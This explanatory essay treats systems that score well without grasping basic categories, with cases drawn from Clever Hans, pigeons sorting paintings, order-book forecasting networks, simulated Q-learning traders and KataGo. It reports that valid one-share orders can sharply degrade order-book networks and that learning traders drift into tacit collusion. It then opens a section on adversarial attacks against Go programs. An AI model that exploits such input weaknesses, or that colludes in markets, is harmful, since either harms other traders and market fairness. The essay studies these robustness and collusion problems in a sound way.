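# Narrow competence without conceptual understanding: why systems can excel at a task while lacking basic categories

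## What does it mean to be good at a task and lack a basic category?

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, such as games won or photographs labelled correctly. A system trained this way can score very high and still fail to make a distinction that a child, or someone a week into the field, makes easily. Psychologists found the same combination in animals long before neural networks existed, and their experiments are still the clearest models of the problem.

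Task competence means a reliably high score on a stated measure across a stated range of situations. A satellite navigation device may be competent at finding fast routes on the roads in its map, but this doesn't imply that it can handle a road that opened last week. For a system that learns, the relevant range is the training distribution, meaning the situations in the data it learned from and how often each occurs.

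### Categories, and which of them are basic

A category is a group of things that a person or machine treats alike for some purpose. A cook counts tomatoes as vegetables and a botanist counts them as fruits, and both are right for their purposes.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tried to explain why some categories come more easily than others. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) distinguishes three levels. Chair is at the basic level, furniture is superordinate (more general), and kitchen chair is subordinate (more specific). In the study, 200 students listed the attributes of everyday things from their names, and seven judges then corrected the lists. No common attribute survived for furniture. Chair, table and lamp averaged seven each, and more specific names such as kitchen chair averaged 7.8. Chair therefore conveys much more information than furniture,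 but kitchen chair adds very little to chair.

Their explanation uses cue validity. The validity of a cue *x* for a category *y* is the conditional probability P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a thing belongs to *y* given that it has *x*. Feathers are an excellent cue for bird, but legs are a poor cue for chair because tables and dogs have them too. Adding up the validities of all a category's attributes gives a total for the category, which can exceed 1 and so is not a probability. The total is highest for intermediate categories such as chair. Furniture scores low because its members share so few attributes, and kitchen chair scores low because nearly everything true of kitchen chairs is also true of other chairs.

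Rosch and colleagues had expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic categories, but for their students tree, fish and bird already functioned as basic categories. In the corrected lists, bird had 14 attributes and the individual kinds of bird had only 16. The researchers wondered whether a fish specialist would have treated trout as basic. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later took up the more general question of how far the basic level depends on the world and how far it depends on the perceiver.

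A basic category, as the term applies to machines, is one that a child or a beginner in the field can apply correctly with little instruction. The term covers more than Rosch's basic level, which includes "dog" but not the broader category "animal." Both count as basic here, and so does a surrounded group of stones, which beginners at the board game Go learn about in their first lesson.

### Representations, proxies and shifts

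A representation is the pattern of internal values that a trained network produces from an input. For example, a phone app that groups photographs by person turns each face into a list of numbers and puts two faces together if their lists are close. Anything the app has learned about a user's grandmother is in how the lists for her pictures resemble one another and differ from the rest, so no single number has to mean "grandmother".

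A proxy is a feature that can stand in for a category in the training data because the two go together there. Suppose a shopper picks out lactose-free milk by its purple carton. He is right every time, because his supermarket sells no other milk in purple. Then the dairy changes its packaging, or he goes to another shop, and he comes home with the wrong milk. The change of packaging or shop is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training distribution.

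In Rosch's terms, purple had a cue validity close to 1 in that one shop. People rely on cues all day, and correlated attributes make basic categories easy, so relying on a cue is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when the cue stops matching the category and no other information is available, unlike for a shopper who also reads the ingredients. Training often produces systems that have learned only the cue, a tendency researchers call shortcut learning.

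### Three ways to lack a category

A network that forecasts the next price from past prices and trading volumes cannot tell a cat from a dog, because it has never received a picture, sound or word about either. This is a lack through *missing inputs*, and anyone could have predicted it before training began. The failure is equally certain whether the network has mastered its market or learned nothing at all, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how well the network learned. It may still be a good reason not to use the network for a job that involves cats.

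An *unlearned category* is one that the task calls for and that could be learned from the inputs, but that the system did not learn in training. This kind of failure shows that the system's high score came from something other than the category, and that the score will last only as long as that other source does.

A system has an *unused category* when it can define the category but does not apply it. For example, a learner driver may write out the right-of-way rule perfectly in the theory exam and then pull out in front of a bus. Among machines, this problem arises mainly in those that produce language. This failure shows that training produced the definition without connecting it to the behaviour, and that asking for definitions is a poor way to test the behaviour.

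It can be hard to tell whether a system failed to learn a category or lacked the inputs to learn it. If two situations in different categories produce identical inputs, no learner could separate them. But the inputs often differ slightly. Shares in a pet-food maker and shares in a bank, for example, may move differently enough for their prices to carry some trace of the distinction, and how much a system can fairly be expected to learn then depends on the amount of data. A critic should show that the inputs contained a category in usable form before saying that the system failed to learn it.

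### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic in a Berlin courtyard. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a forefoot. He appeared to read numerals, add, spell with a table of letters, and know the calendar. In September a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. Hans even answered strangers while von Osten was away. This was a much weaker control than people thought, because someone who knew the answer was still present.

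The psychologist Oskar Pfungst conducted the decisive experiments that October and November, and his book about them appeared in German in 1907. Pfungst (1911) explained in *Clever Hans* that the case needed a control: questions whose answers nobody present knew. He alternated these with ordinary questions so that a tired horse or a strange set-up could not account for the errors. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when no person could see the number card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

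The next trials tested whether Hans was getting help from what he saw. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, and in many trials it was unclear whether he had looked around them. He got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signs. The small blinders therefore supported the wrong conclusion, which can be worse than having no control at all.

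Hans was responding to tiny movements. After asking a question, people bent forward to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked upward, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. This is stronger evidence than the test with blinders, because Hans followed the proxy even when it led to a wrong answer.

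Hans never learned the category of number, even though he was shown numerals and the task involved number. He did have a real skill, though not the one the exhibitions advertised. He reacted within about a third of a second to movements that most onlookers never noticed.

### Pigeons and painters

The pigeons are a harder case because they passed their controls. Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, trained birds to respond to one painter's work and not the other's, with ten paintings by each. The birds might have relied on a proxy, such as colour or Picasso's typically sharper edges, so the experimenters tested them with colour removed and with the images blurred. The birds might also have memorised the twenty slides, so the experimenters showed them paintings they had never seen. The birds kept sorting correctly throughout,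 though less well when the pictures were upside down. They also tended to treat Braque, another cubist, like Picasso, and Cézanne like Monet.

A peck at a Braque is an error if the category is "painted by Picasso", but a success if it is "cubist". The training pictures were typical works from Picasso's cubist period and fit both descriptions, so the birds' behaviour cannot be marked right or wrong until someone says which category was meant.

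A third possibility is that the birds used neither. In *Learning an Artist's Style*, Vokey and Tangen put one of Watanabe's two sets of paintings through a very simple program. It cut random blocks out of each scanned picture and compressed them by principal component analysis, a method that finds the few pixel patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of images. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence and compares the sum with a threshold, then sorted the blocks by painter. With only the first eight or so patterns, the program reproduced the birds' results on grey, blurred, reversed and new pictures. This does not prove that pigeons use the same method, but it shows that the controls, which removed colour, sharpness and familiarity one at a time, did not rule out the use of a blend of coarse visual patterns. *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso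 paintings* (2013) reports the same ability in an insect, so the task does not require a bird's brain.

### Four tests

Researchers who want to know what a machine has learned rely mostly on four tests, and the animal experiments already contain two of them.

The simplest way to test whether a system has a category is to pick inputs for which the category and the suspected proxy give different answers, as Pfungst did with cards the questioner couldn't see, and check which one the output matches. This requires someone to suspect the right proxy first, and spectators watched Hans for months without doing so. Even when a system passes, as the pigeons did, many different rules may still fit its answers.

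To test a system with *small changes to the input*, the tester alters one feature of a single example, holds the rest fixed and measures how the output changes. *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation* (Anderson, Parra and colleagues, 2020) summarises older research in which experimenters pasted human figures into familiar photographs that had contained none. The pigeons then sorted these photographs with the pictures of people, so the background could not have been their cue. The main weakness of this method is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. An edit can also make the input so unlike the training data that a wrong answer reflects only the strangeness of the picture. This may explain the pigeons' poorer scores on upside-down paintings.

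A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a given property from a network's representation. The researcher runs thousands of labelled inputs through the network without changing it and records its representation of each one, a list of internal values **h**. A linear probe then learns weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w** · **h** + *b* is positive for, say, animals and negative for everything else. Its accuracy on new inputs measures how easily the property can be read from the representation.

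But a probe can find information that the system never uses. In a network that grades fruit by ripeness, a probe may be able to tell whether a photograph was taken indoors because the representation preserves brightness, even though the grade does not depend on where the photograph was taken. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to alter the representation along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes. They also need a baseline from the raw input, since a probe may succeed only because the information was already easy to read there. Vokey and Tangen's classifier, for example, beat chance on raw pixels, without any learned representation. A probe may also fail even when the information is present, if its form is too complicated for a small model to read.

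Interpreting brain recordings involves a related difficulty. Anderson and colleagues recorded neurons in pigeons that were sorting Monets from Picassos, and in one region the activity mainly reflected reward. They could tell this because half the birds earned food for Monets and half for Picassos. If every bird had earned food for Monets, a probe that seemed to detect Monets from those cells' activity might have been detecting the expectation of food.

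The last test is *extrapolation after a little retraining*. Researchers train the system further on a handful of examples of a new task, then see how it handles other cases. If a postal worker is told that three particular parcels go by air, and all three are small and bound for Japan, he might next send other small parcels by air, or other parcels for Japan. His choice shows how he was already grouping parcels. The test is especially useful for claims that a system has a world model, an internal model of the states and rules of the environment that produces the data, because a system with such a model should generalize new tasks according to those states. Its weakness is that retraining changes the system, so the outcome can depend on how many examples the researchers use, how long they train and which new task they choose. A worker who sorts by size may also know where Japan is, so the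 test shows which grouping a system falls back on, but not which others it has.

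## What does a trading system represent about the things it trades?

A person who buys shares in a supermarket usually knows that it is a supermarket, but a network trained on an exchange's record of orders cannot learn this, because the record doesn't include what companies sell. Since this gap comes from missing inputs, it is more useful to ask how much such a network can do without the category of company, and whether it has learned the simpler categories that its inputs do contain.

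### How an order book works

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. An exchange matches these offers where it can and keeps the rest in a list, the limit order book. Sirignano and Cont (2018) give this small example in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell orders (asks) | $80.03 | 200 |
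| | $80.02 | 0 |
| | $80.01 | 400 |
| | $80.00 | 1,100 |
| Buy orders (bids) | $79.99 | 1,000 |
| | $79.98 | 500 |
| | $79.97 | 50 |
| | $79.96 | 400 |

The best ask is the lowest price at which anybody will sell, here $80.00. The best bid is the highest price at which anybody will buy, here $79.99. The one-cent gap is the spread, and the point halfway between the two prices, $79.995, is the mid-price. Most forecasting networks are built to predict the mid-price.

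Suppose somebody now wants to buy 1,200 shares at once. She gets the 1,100 on offer at $80.00 and another 100 at $80.01. Nothing is left at $80.00, so the best ask rises to $80.01 and the mid-price to $80.00. If she had wanted to sell 1,200 shares instead, she would have used up the bids for 1,000 shares at $79.99, and the mid-price would have fallen to $79.99. The price moves when the orders at the best price on one side run out, which is why the sizes waiting on each side help predict the next move.

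Traders often summarise these sizes with the micro-price, an average of the best ask and best bid weighted by the queues. If *V*a and *V*b are the numbers of shares at the best ask and best bid, and *P*a and *P*b their prices, then

*I* = *V*b / (*V*a + *V*b), and micro-price = *I* · *P*a + (1 − *I*) · *P*b.

In the example, *I* is 1,000 / 2,100, or about 0.476, and the micro-price is about $79.9948. The micro-price is slightly below the mid-price because more shares are waiting to be sold than bought, which makes a fall slightly more likely. Sirignano and Cont's network learned a similar but nonlinear relation from its data.

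### From the book to a forecast

In *DeepLOB*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) describe a network that makes forecasts from such order books. They used every change to the order books of five London shares (Lloyds, Barclays, Tesco, BT and Vodafone) during 2017. They trained the network on the first six months of data, tuned it on the next three and tested it on the last three.

Each input is the 100 most recent states of one share's order book. A state has 40 numbers, which are the price and size at the ten best levels on each side. The book changed every 0.192 seconds on average, so an input covers about 19 seconds of trading.

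The network has to choose between three answers: up, down and flat. To decide which is right, Zhang and colleagues averaged the last *k* mid-prices to get *m*₋ and the next *k* to get *m*₊, and then calculated the relative change

*l* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / *m*₋.

A value above a small threshold counts as up, a value below minus that threshold counts as down, and anything in between is flat. With *k* = 20, the forecast reaches about four seconds ahead.

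The first layer of the network combines each price with the size beside it. The second combines the ask and the bid at each level, so it can calculate something like a micro-price for each of the ten levels, not only the best one. A third step merges the ten levels into a summary of that moment. Further filters detect patterns across successive moments, and a recurrent layer processes the results in order, carrying a memory forward from one moment to the next. The last layer gives a probability for each answer. If the queue of sellers at $80.00 kept growing while the queue of buyers at $79.99 shrank, we would expect the probability of "down" to rise.

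In the test months, DeepLOB was right 70.17% of the time for *k* = 20 and 61.52% for *k* = 100. The three answers were about equally common, so random guessing would score about 33%.

### What never reaches the network

An input to DeepLOB has 4,000 numbers, none of which represents Tesco, groceries or the type of asset. A government bond's order book could have the same columns, but DeepLOB never received one, so it never had to distinguish shares from other assets.

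The book also omits the reason for a trade. A pension fund that sells 1,000 shares to pay its members produces the same entry as a trader who sells 1,000 because she expects bad news. An order may not even reflect a wish to trade. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that more than 90% of orders are cancelled.

A network could still, in principle, tell companies apart, because their shares differ in price, usual queue length and how fast their order books change. But Zhang and colleagues removed some of this information before training by rescaling each share's numbers using its own average and variability over the previous five days. A share that costs 70 pence and one that costs £2 can therefore produce very similar inputs.

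### Companies the network has never seen

This rescaling would be a bad idea if the forecast depended on knowing the company. Sirignano and Cont tested whether it does, using records of every order, cancellation and transaction for about 1,000 NASDAQ stocks. They trained one "universal" network on pooled data from many stocks, and separate networks on one stock each. Each network predicted whether the next change in the mid-price would be up or down, so random guessing would score 50%.

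Sirignano and Cont trained the universal network on 464 shares and tested it on 25 others that were not in its training data. They also trained a specialist network on each of the 25. The universal network beat the specialist on all 25 shares, by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Another universal network, whose training data included the 25 shares, did only 0.15 points better on average than the first. Data from a particular company therefore added almost nothing once a network had trained on hundreds of other order books.

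The specialist networks performed worse because they had too little data. A year of pooled records is roughly equivalent to 500 years of records for a single share, and the universal network's advantage was largest for the shares with the shortest records.

If the kind of company mattered, sorting the shares before training should improve the forecasts. Sirignano and Cont tried sorting them by sector, and also by whether the smallest permitted price step is large or small relative to the share's price. Neither helped. The universal network, without any adjustment, also kept its accuracy on 500 unfamiliar shares when they retested it about 18 months after training.

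DeepLOB passed a smaller test of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the order books of two banks, a supermarket and two telephone companies, then tested it on those of HSBC, Glencore, Centrica, BP and ITV, which include a mining company, an oil company and a broadcaster. For *k* = 20, its accuracy was 68.62% on the new shares and 70.17% on the original ones. For *k* = 100, the two accuracies were almost equal.

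So a network doesn't need a category of company to forecast the next few seconds of a share's price. The networks may still have one, since they may group order books in some way of their own. Sirignano and Cont suspect, for example, that the universal network learned to rescale its inputs by itself. The data covered only shares, so the results don't show whether the same is true of bonds or wheat. The forecasts were also very short, and someone who plans to hold a share for ten years has good reason to know what the company sells.

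### A one-share order

Having no information about the company hardly hurts these networks' performance. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) reports a more damaging failure, which occurred even though the inputs contained the information the networks needed.

The usual input lists the orders by rank. Level 1 on the ask side is the cheapest offer, level 2 is the next cheapest, and the list skips prices at which nobody has placed an order. In the example book nobody offers shares at $80.02, so level 3 is the 200 shares at $80.03. If somebody then offers a single share at $80.02, that share becomes level 3, the 200 shares move to level 4, and everything behind them moves back a place. If the list has room for ten levels, the old tenth level drops off.

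A beginner who compared the two order books would see little difference. The mid-price is the same, and there is one more share for sale. But the list of numbers the network receives may be very different. In an example that Wu and colleagues constructed, four one-share orders changed the list's entries by a total of nearly 400.

To measure the effect on forecasts, they used ten days of records for five shares on the Helsinki exchange. They trained several kinds of network on ordinary order books, then filled empty price levels with orders of the smallest size in the test data only. All the added orders lay behind the best bid and best ask, so the mid-price and the correct answers stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the networks. "LSTM" is a simple recurrent network, and "TCN" is a network that applies filters over time.

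| Network | Form of the input | Ordinary books | Orders planted on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Ranked list | 52.98 | 49.40 |
| LSTM | Ranked list | 70.74 | 57.79 |
| DeepLOB | Ranked list | 77.30 | 51.35 |
| LSTM | Market depth | 77.46 | 77.47 |
| TCN | Market depth | 78.81 | 78.80 |

DeepLOB was the best network on ordinary ranked lists, but its score fell the most when orders were planted, ending up close to the linear model's. The text of Wu and colleagues' paper also gives a lower score for DeepLOB, 47.5%, which does not match the paper's table. Planting orders on only one side of the book did less harm, and DeepLOB scored 69.02% with planted asks and 63.94% with planted bids.

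Wu and colleagues corrected this by changing the input. They gave every price step near the mid-price a fixed place in the list, with a zero wherever there was no order. An order for one share at $80.02 then changes a single 0 to a 1 and moves nothing else. In a second version, which they call market depth, each place holds the total number of shares on offer between the mid-price and that price. Planted orders had almost no effect on any network that received either version. The new inputs also improved forecasts on ordinary order books, by nearly seven points for the LSTM.

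DeepLOB's filters work only with the ranked list, so Wu and colleagues could not fix DeepLOB by changing its input. The evidence that the input matters comes mainly from the LSTM and two simpler networks, which they tested with both kinds of input.

The network seems not to have learned the relevant category. The ranked list gives the price of every order, so a network could have learned to treat orders by their size and distance from the mid-price. But in ordinary order books, rank is a good proxy for distance, because the third-best offer is usually only a few price steps away. The planted orders separated rank from distance, much as Pfungst's hidden cards separated the right number from the questioner's posture.

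The networks may instead have failed because books with so few gaps were rare in the training data. Wu and colleagues also suggest that DeepLOB was overfitted, meaning that it had learned details peculiar to its training data. Either way, the weakness matters in practice because the planted orders are valid and other traders could place them.

### What the 2025 benchmark adds

In *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book*, Zhong, Lin and Yang (2025) compared nine networks, including DeepLOB, on LOBench, their benchmark of 2019 order books from five companies on China's Shenzhen exchange. In one part, they checked Sirignano and Cont's finding in a different market by training each network to forecast the shares of Ping An Bank and then testing it on four other companies, including a property developer, a drinks company and a drug maker.

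All nine did far better than guessing. DeepLOB came first among the networks given no further training, with an average precision of 0.71 and an average recall of 0.68. Precision is the proportion of a network's answers of a given kind that are right, and recall is the proportion of real cases of that kind that it finds. Again, a network trained on a bank's shares could forecast those of a drinks company.

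Zhong and colleagues got a still better result, about 0.73 on both measures, from a network that had first learned to compress order books and rebuild them. They conclude that this kind of general training produces representations that transfer more easily. They may be right, but the comparison was uneven, because they trained the final part of that network on a limited amount of data from each new company and gave the other networks none.

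The same study tested more directly what the networks preserve about a book. Each network compressed 100 states of a book into 256 numbers, and a decoder then rebuilt the states from those numbers. In a real book, the second-best ask is always higher than the best ask, and every ask is higher than every bid. In the sample that Zhong and colleagues plotted, DeepLOB's rebuilt prices shifted and ran together, making the levels hard to tell apart. Most of the other networks kept the levels in order. The training penalized prices in the wrong order, which probably helped them, though DeepLOB had the same penalty.

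DeepLOB was therefore the best at forecasting unfamiliar shares but among the worst at keeping the prices apart. We shouldn't make too much of this contrast, because the two results came from separate training runs and on some shares DeepLOB's rebuilt books were no worse than the others'. But it suggests that a network design can forecast unfamiliar shares well without being good at representing one of the simplest rules of an order book.

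Rescaling the data before training can make the rule hard to see. Researchers often rescale each column of an order book separately, by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Suppose the best ask averages $80.00 and the second-best $80.02, and both have a standard deviation of 10 cents. When they are at $80.05 and $80.06, the rescaled values are 0.5 and 0.4, so the higher price has the lower number. A network could learn to undo this, but it is odd to make that necessary. Zhong and colleagues instead rescaled all the prices together, which keeps them in order.

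The benchmark did not include Wu and colleagues' experiment with planted orders, so it supports the finding about unfamiliar companies but does not show whether newer networks still fail when somebody offers one share at a price with no other orders.

### Looking for the company inside the network

None of these order-book studies trained a probe to read the sector or type of asset from a network's representation. Zhang and colleagues instead used LIME, which changes parts of one input and records how the forecast responds. They found that the prices and sizes that influenced DeepLOB's forecast were spread across much of the book, but LIME could not show whether the network had combined them into anything like the category "bank". Zhong and colleagues leave to future work the more basic question of whether similar books have similar representations.

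A probe for a company's sector would be easy to build from the order books of many banks and retailers. It would need to be compared with a baseline built from the raw order books, because queue lengths may already identify the company. Even if the probe succeeded, the forecasts may depend little on the sector information it found, since sorting stocks by sector did not improve Sirignano and Cont's forecasts.

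Probe results for asset type would be harder to interpret. Even if a network had trained only on shares, a probe might separate its representations of bond order books from those of share order books, perhaps because bonds trade less often or in different price steps. That separation alone would not mean the network had a category for bonds.

### Do these systems excel at trading?

The results so far concern forecasting, but a good forecast does not always make money. Zhang and colleagues simulated a simple trader that buys one share when DeepLOB predicts "up" and sells it when the prediction changes to "down". The trader also does the reverse to profit from falling prices, and closes any open position at the end of each day. Profits were reliably above zero for every stock they tested.

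But the simulated trader always dealt at the mid-price and paid no fees. In the example book, someone who buys at once pays $80.00, and someone who sells at once gets $79.99. If the whole book then moves up by half a cent, the buyer still loses half a cent when she sells, even though the forecast was right. Zhang and colleagues reply that a trader could avoid paying the spread by placing a limit order for either the purchase or the sale and waiting for somebody to accept it. This is a fair point, but the order may go unfilled. Sellers are also most eager to accept a standing bid when the price is about to fall, and the buyer would rather not buy then.

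Zhang and colleagues present the simulation as a way to compare networks, not as a finished trading strategy. The simulation also shows that accuracy and profit are only loosely connected. Their longer forecasts were less accurate than the short ones but earned more in total because the signal was steadier.

The returns of AI-run investment funds would be a tougher test, since they include the costs. But returns also depend on fees, risk limits and people who can overrule the system, so they would be weak evidence of what a forecasting network represents. Any claim that the order-book networks excel should be narrow. They predict the next few seconds much better than chance, and Sirignano and Cont's networks beat linear models by roughly five to ten percentage points for most shares.

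### Simulated traders that hold back

Other systems learn to trade directly, with profit as the measure of success. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied simulated traders of this kind in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The US National Bureau of Economic Research issued a version in July 2025, but the details and figures below come from a March 2025 draft. Because the market is simulated, we know exactly what each trader receives.

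In each period, the traders trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period. Its final value, *v*, is random. The basic version has two speculators, and both learn *v* before they trade. A speculator that buys *x* units at price *p* earns (*v* − *p*)*x*. The other participants are noise traders, whose orders are random; a group of investors, who buy more when the price is low compared with the asset's usual value; and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the total orders.

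If *v* is high, both speculators can profit by buying, but their purchases push the price up towards *v*, which reduces both their profits. Each would profit most by buying a lot while the other bought little. Under ordinary competition both buy heavily and their profits shrink, whereas in a cartel both would buy less.

Each speculator is a program that learns by trial and error, using Q-learning. Its inputs are the asset's current value and the asset's value and price in the previous period. It does not receive the other speculator's orders. For every combination of these inputs, it keeps a score for each of 15 possible order sizes. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, this makes a table of 46,500 scores, which is all the information the program holds about the market.

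After each trade the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − *α*) · old score + *α* · (profit + *ρ* · best score in the next situation).

The forgetting rate *α* determines how fast new results replace old ones, and the discount factor *ρ* determines how much future profits count. Dou and colleagues set *α* at 0.01 and *ρ* at 0.95. Suppose an order has a score of 10 and earns a profit of 1, and the best score in the next situation is also 10. The result is worth 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, so the order's score moves 1% of the way from 10 to 10.5, which makes it 10.005.

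At first the program often picks orders at random so that it tries them all. Over time it does this less often and increasingly picks the order with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions. They continued each one until the speculators' choices had not changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

They measured the outcome on a scale from competition to cartel:

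Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 if the speculators earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading and many investors who buy when prices are low, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the speculators' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. This implies that even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% above that level.

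### Two routes to the same profits

In this quiet market, the speculators had learned something close to a price-trigger strategy, which economists described in the 1980s. Both speculators trade lightly while the price stays near the level that light trading would produce. If the price moves too far from that level, both trade heavily for a while and earn less. The prospect of lower profits discourages either one from starting to trade heavily.

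Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders that moved the price against the speculators. The speculators did not react when the extra order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more heavily in the next period, by roughly the same amount in all three cases, and slightly more than usual in the period after that. A reaction that starts at a threshold and then hardly grows with the size of the order is typical of a price trigger.

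The experiment also shows a limit of the strategy. Neither speculator had bought too much, yet both reacted as if one of them had. The price was their only clue, and they could not tell whether a speculator or a noise trader had moved it, because both can affect it in the same way. Human traders with the same information would face the same problem.

Dou and colleagues tested whether this relied on the previous price by removing it from the speculators' inputs, and Δ fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance to the theory, because it shows that the extra profits depended on the previous price.

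When random trading was heavy, the price carried little information about what the speculators had done, and they no longer reacted to an unexpected order. Their profits were still well above the competitive level, which Dou and colleagues attribute to "artificial stupidity".

Suppose a speculator tries a large order and the noise traders happen to push the price against it. It makes a big loss, the order's score drops, and the program stops choosing that order. The program only updates the scores of orders it chooses, so the low score stays. If the noise traders happen to help instead, the program chooses the large order again, and further results bring its inflated score back to a realistic level. Bad luck therefore affects scores for longer than good luck does, especially for large orders, because their results vary most. In the end both speculators place small orders, as they would in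 a cartel.

A person may do the same with restaurants. If he gets food poisoning on his first visit, he never goes back and never learns that the place is usually excellent. If his first meal is unusually good, he goes back and soon learns what the food is normally like.

The two routes respond differently to changes in the market. More random trading reduced the extra profits in quiet markets, where it obscured the price signal, and increased them in noisy markets, where it strengthened the bias. So we can't tell from a single high Δ which route the speculators have learned.

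These are simulations of a small, artificial market, and Dou and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept. The speculators all used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes both outcomes easier to reach. Real trading systems may use quite different methods.

### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", which he argued means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in a paper whose abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent, and he asked how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement.

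Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour rather than intent. Traders collude if together they earn more than they would under competition, and if each could gain in the short run by departing from this behaviour at the others' expense. The simulated speculators collude by this definition but not by Brown's, and the simulations cannot show which definition is better.

Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy market. In the quiet one, something at least works like an agreement, since heavy trading leads to a period of low profits for everyone. In the noisy market, each speculator has separately learned to underrate large orders. Calling this collusion treats a shared mistake as a cartel.

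The choice of word also affects what a regulator would look for. A search for messages or intentions would find nothing in either market, because the speculators' tables contain only scores for orders. The two markets would also need different remedies. In the quiet market, taking away the previous price was enough. In the noisy market, the speculators were not reacting to price shocks, and the extra profits depended mainly on the forgetting rate. Profits were higher when the programs forgot faster, so the remedy there would be programs that learn more slowly and remember more.

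## How can a Go program beat professionals and misjudge a simple group of stones?

In Go, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck, so a program has all the information it needs to judge whether a group of stones is in danger. Missing information therefore cannot explain why KataGo, a program that plays far better than any professional, misjudges one kind of group that amateurs judge easily.

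### Liberties, capture and death

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Once placed, stones never move to another crossing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty crossings directly next to a group are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side there have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty *captures* the group and removes all its stones from the board.

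A group with only one liberty left is in *atari*, and players also use the word for the move that puts it there. Suppose White has two stones side by side and Black has filled five of their six liberties. White can play on the sixth, which adds a stone to the group and may give it new liberties. If she plays elsewhere, Black can capture both stones on his next turn.

A group is *alive* if its owner can always prevent its capture, and *dead* if even the best play cannot save it. Most groups live by enclosing two separate empty points. To capture such a group, the opponent would have to fill both points, but a stone placed on either one would have no liberties, so the opponent can fill neither. Dead stones may stay on the board for a long time, because capturing them takes moves and is rarely urgent. But they can come back to life if the stones around them are in danger.

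### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The search starts from the current board and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value of each move that led there. Each such pass is called a visit.

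Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule that determines which move the search follows. On KataGo's own turns, it is the move with the highest

score = *V* + *α* · *P* · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*).

*V* is the average value of the positions examined after that move, *n* is the number of those positions, and *P* is the policy's probability for the move. *N* is the number of positions examined from the current position, including the current position itself, and *α* is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest result.

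Suppose *α* is 1 and *N* is 101. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 49 examined positions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10 / 50 = 0.70. Move B has a lower average value (0.55) and a lower probability (0.2), but only 4 examined positions, so it scores 0.55 + 0.2 × 10 / 5 = 0.95 and the search examines it next. When the search ends, KataGo favours the moves it examined most.

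KataGo's network learns by playing against itself. Training moves the policy towards the moves that the search rated highest and the value towards the result of each game. The 2022 network had trained on about 57 million games. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of a weak professional even without search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

The rule of capture is ordinary code in the program, so the search always removes the right stones. But the search can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, and the network evaluates the position at the end of each one examined. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search repeats the mistake unless it reaches the capture.

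### The ring

KataGo misjudges a group of its own stones that forms a ring around a small enemy group, with more enemy stones surrounding the ring from outside. The enemy stones inside have few liberties, so KataGo can capture them, which opens up space in the middle and makes the ring safe. If KataGo waits too long, its opponent fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring.

Suppose the ring has six liberties and the group inside it has two. KataGo needs two moves to capture the inner group, while its opponent needs six to capture the ring. KataGo can lose the ring only by putting off those two moves until the ring has almost no liberties left. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can defend correctly virtually every time by capturing the inner group first.

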